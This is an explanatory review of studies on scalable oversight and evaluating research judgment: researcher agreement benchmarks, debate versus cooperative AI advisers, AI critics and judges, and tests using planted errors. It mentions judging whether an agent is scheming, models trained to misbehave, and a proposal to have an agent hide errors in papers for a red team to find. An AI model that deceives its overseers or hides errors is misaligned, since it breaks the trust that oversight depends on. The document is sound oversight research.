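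The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the discussion. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

| First researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
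| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise overall agreement in the study by Baig and colleagues. They emphasise the rise from 53% agreement for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strongly confident ones afterwards. But among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose by nine points, which could easily be chance with only 65 comparisons after discussion and 76 before. Discussion also didn't increase agreement between separate groups at NeurIPS or in the mock NIH panels.

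These figures may understate how reliable the researchers are. An AI system had already discarded the weaker proposals over several rounds, and raters agree less when proposals are closer in quality. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their own area.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A careful second reading could fix the misreadings, and experiments could settle some of the different expectations, but neither would settle how much novelty should count. A language model sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are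 rough.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident about which was better and scored the two at least two points apart out of five. Other researchers agreed with those choices 77% of the time. The best AI model tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions, partly because it gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question when both answered the same one. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that scored 77% would be about as good as a researcher at predicting other researchers' preferences, but it might not be able to pick the research that works.

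Benchmarks for conceptual research face the same problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of the kind of reasoning used in philosophy and in forecasting the future of AI. Its main dataset relies on experts' ratings of arguments because there is no answer key.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey by AE Studio of about 125 alignment researchers, who predicted very well which research directions their colleagues considered promising. Yet they generally doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its research covered enough of the plausible approaches. AE Studio works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the survey is a reason not to treat a popular approach as a proven one.

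### What scalable oversight leaves to the expert

In scalable oversight, AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. Bowkis and colleagues think that better training for judges and structured group methods such as Delphi would improve human judgment, but probably not enough.

People can break a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether an agent is scheming, they might ask what each experiment found, whether its code was correct and how relevant it is to the real agent. They can check the code fairly easily. But the experiment may have used a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave, and an expert still has to judge how much that model resembles the real agent. Decomposition helps if this judgment is easier than the original one. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle the correlations between them well. Bowkis and colleagues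 suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, especially informative studies. People could check these more carefully and would have fewer correlations to work out.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two AI advisers look for the point that causes their disagreement and may change their minds. Weaker AI models judged 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the advisers disagreed and exactly one adviser was right.

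| Basis for the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Debate helped the judges a lot, but picking one of the two advisers at random would have been right 50% of the time. The cooperative method did better, though slightly worse than always trusting the stronger adviser. A judge wouldn't necessarily know which adviser was stronger, so the method could still be useful.

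The judges hardly checked the advisers' answers in the cooperative discussions. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and a judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the judge's errors therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which the adviser who was right adopts the other's wrong answer. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. Stronger judges benefited more from debate than from cooperative discussion, and no people took part, so it isn't clear which would help a human expert more. After a debate, the expert must decide which side is right about the point still in dispute, whereas after a cooperative discussion they must decide whether the advisers' agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

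AI systems can also write critiques, and may point out a missing control group that a tired reviewer would overlook. But the expert still has to decide which criticisms matter. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, mixed serious faults with trivial ones. The expert must also judge whether the AI critic has missed something, which is more likely if the critic and the author had the same training.

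Developers can also combine human and AI ratings, or send each case to whichever judge is more reliable on cases of that kind. A small average gap from human scores is poor evidence that an AI judge is reliable. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research proposals differed from a human panel's by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.57 for human reviewers. Yet the AI judges didn't consistently separate strong proposals from weak ones. A judge can get a small average error by giving every proposal a middling score. A Claude Sonnet model scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average, but its scores correlated with the panel's more strongly than any other AI judge's, at 0.46. It could be more useful than GPT-4.1, since a developer can easily adjust scores that are consistently too low. Experts still have to decide how much weight to give each judge, and they need cases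 with known answers to test that decision.

### Testing oversight on finished research

Finished research can supply those cases. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well by themselves, would then use the model to try to reproduce the results. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard, as well as completed projects that are too recent for the model to know about. A test of this kind could work as follows:

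1. Researchers choose questions whose answers the model and the judges haven't seen.
2. The model produces research on each question, and the researchers compare its conclusions with the known answers.
3. They randomly assign judges to assess the research alone or with an oversight method.
4. They count how often each group approves wrong conclusions and rejects right ones, and compare both groups with simply accepting the model's answer.

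The last comparison matters because a method can greatly improve a weak judge and still do no better than trusting the best adviser, as happened in the cooperative discussions.

Researchers can also plant mistakes. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments and checking whether AI help lets people find flaws they had missed. Philosophy lacks agreed answers, but the person who planted a mistake knows where it is. The test needs many mistakes to be convincing. If judges catch all of 59 planted errors, researchers can be 95% confident that the judges miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind, but if they catch all of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

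Errors that people plant may be easier to find than those that arise from training, because people plant the kinds of mistakes they can imagine. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose telling an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they handle correlated evidence correctly.

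Tests on finished research cover only questions that someone has answered, which may be easier to judge than questions about a future AI system. The most informative cases would be those where most experts were confident and later proved wrong. For example, an oversight method used by physicists in 1880 would have needed to make them doubt the aether before the experiments did.
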